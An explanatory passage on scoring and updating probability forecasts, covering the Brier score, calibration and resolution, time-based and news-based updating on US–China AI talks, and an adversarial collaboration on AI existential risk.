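The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes the chance is *p* but reports *q* can expect a score of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so an honest forecast has the best expected score as long as it does not affect the event.

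A forecaster's score means little without a comparison. Anyone can be right every time on easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise, so Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that the only fair test is to compare forecasters with one another. For a change of direction, the reference class provides a simple baseline. If 25% of similar attempts held, a forecaster who adjusts that figure for each case should, over many cases, score better than someone who always answers 25%. Otherwise the adjustments have added nothing. A conditional forecast is scored only if its condition comes true. Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast because the United States did not restrict computing power before 2026.

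The psychologist Philip Tetlock, quoted in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, says that good forecasting rests on calibration and resolution. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about 10% of them happen. Resolution means giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't, instead of staying near the average. Checking calibration takes many questions. If 20 independent events each have a 10% chance, there is about a 12% chance that none of them will happen, so seeing none happen isn't enough to tell whether a forecaster's 10% estimates were accurate or too high.

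Between results, forecasters should update for the passage of time as well as for news. Without news, the 9% chance of a US–China agreement before 2029 would have fallen to about 7% by December 2026. But in September the two countries agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round planned for November, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). If such talks are twice as likely when an agreement is coming as when it is not, the odds double and the chance rises to about 14%. The factor of two is a guess, but stating it lets others challenge it.

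Some disagreements will last through years of new evidence. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which sceptical and worried forecasters each spent 25 to 100 hours discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median pair differed by 22.7 percentage points. The researchers expected the answer to one of the most informative questions they found, which will be settled in 2030, to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points.
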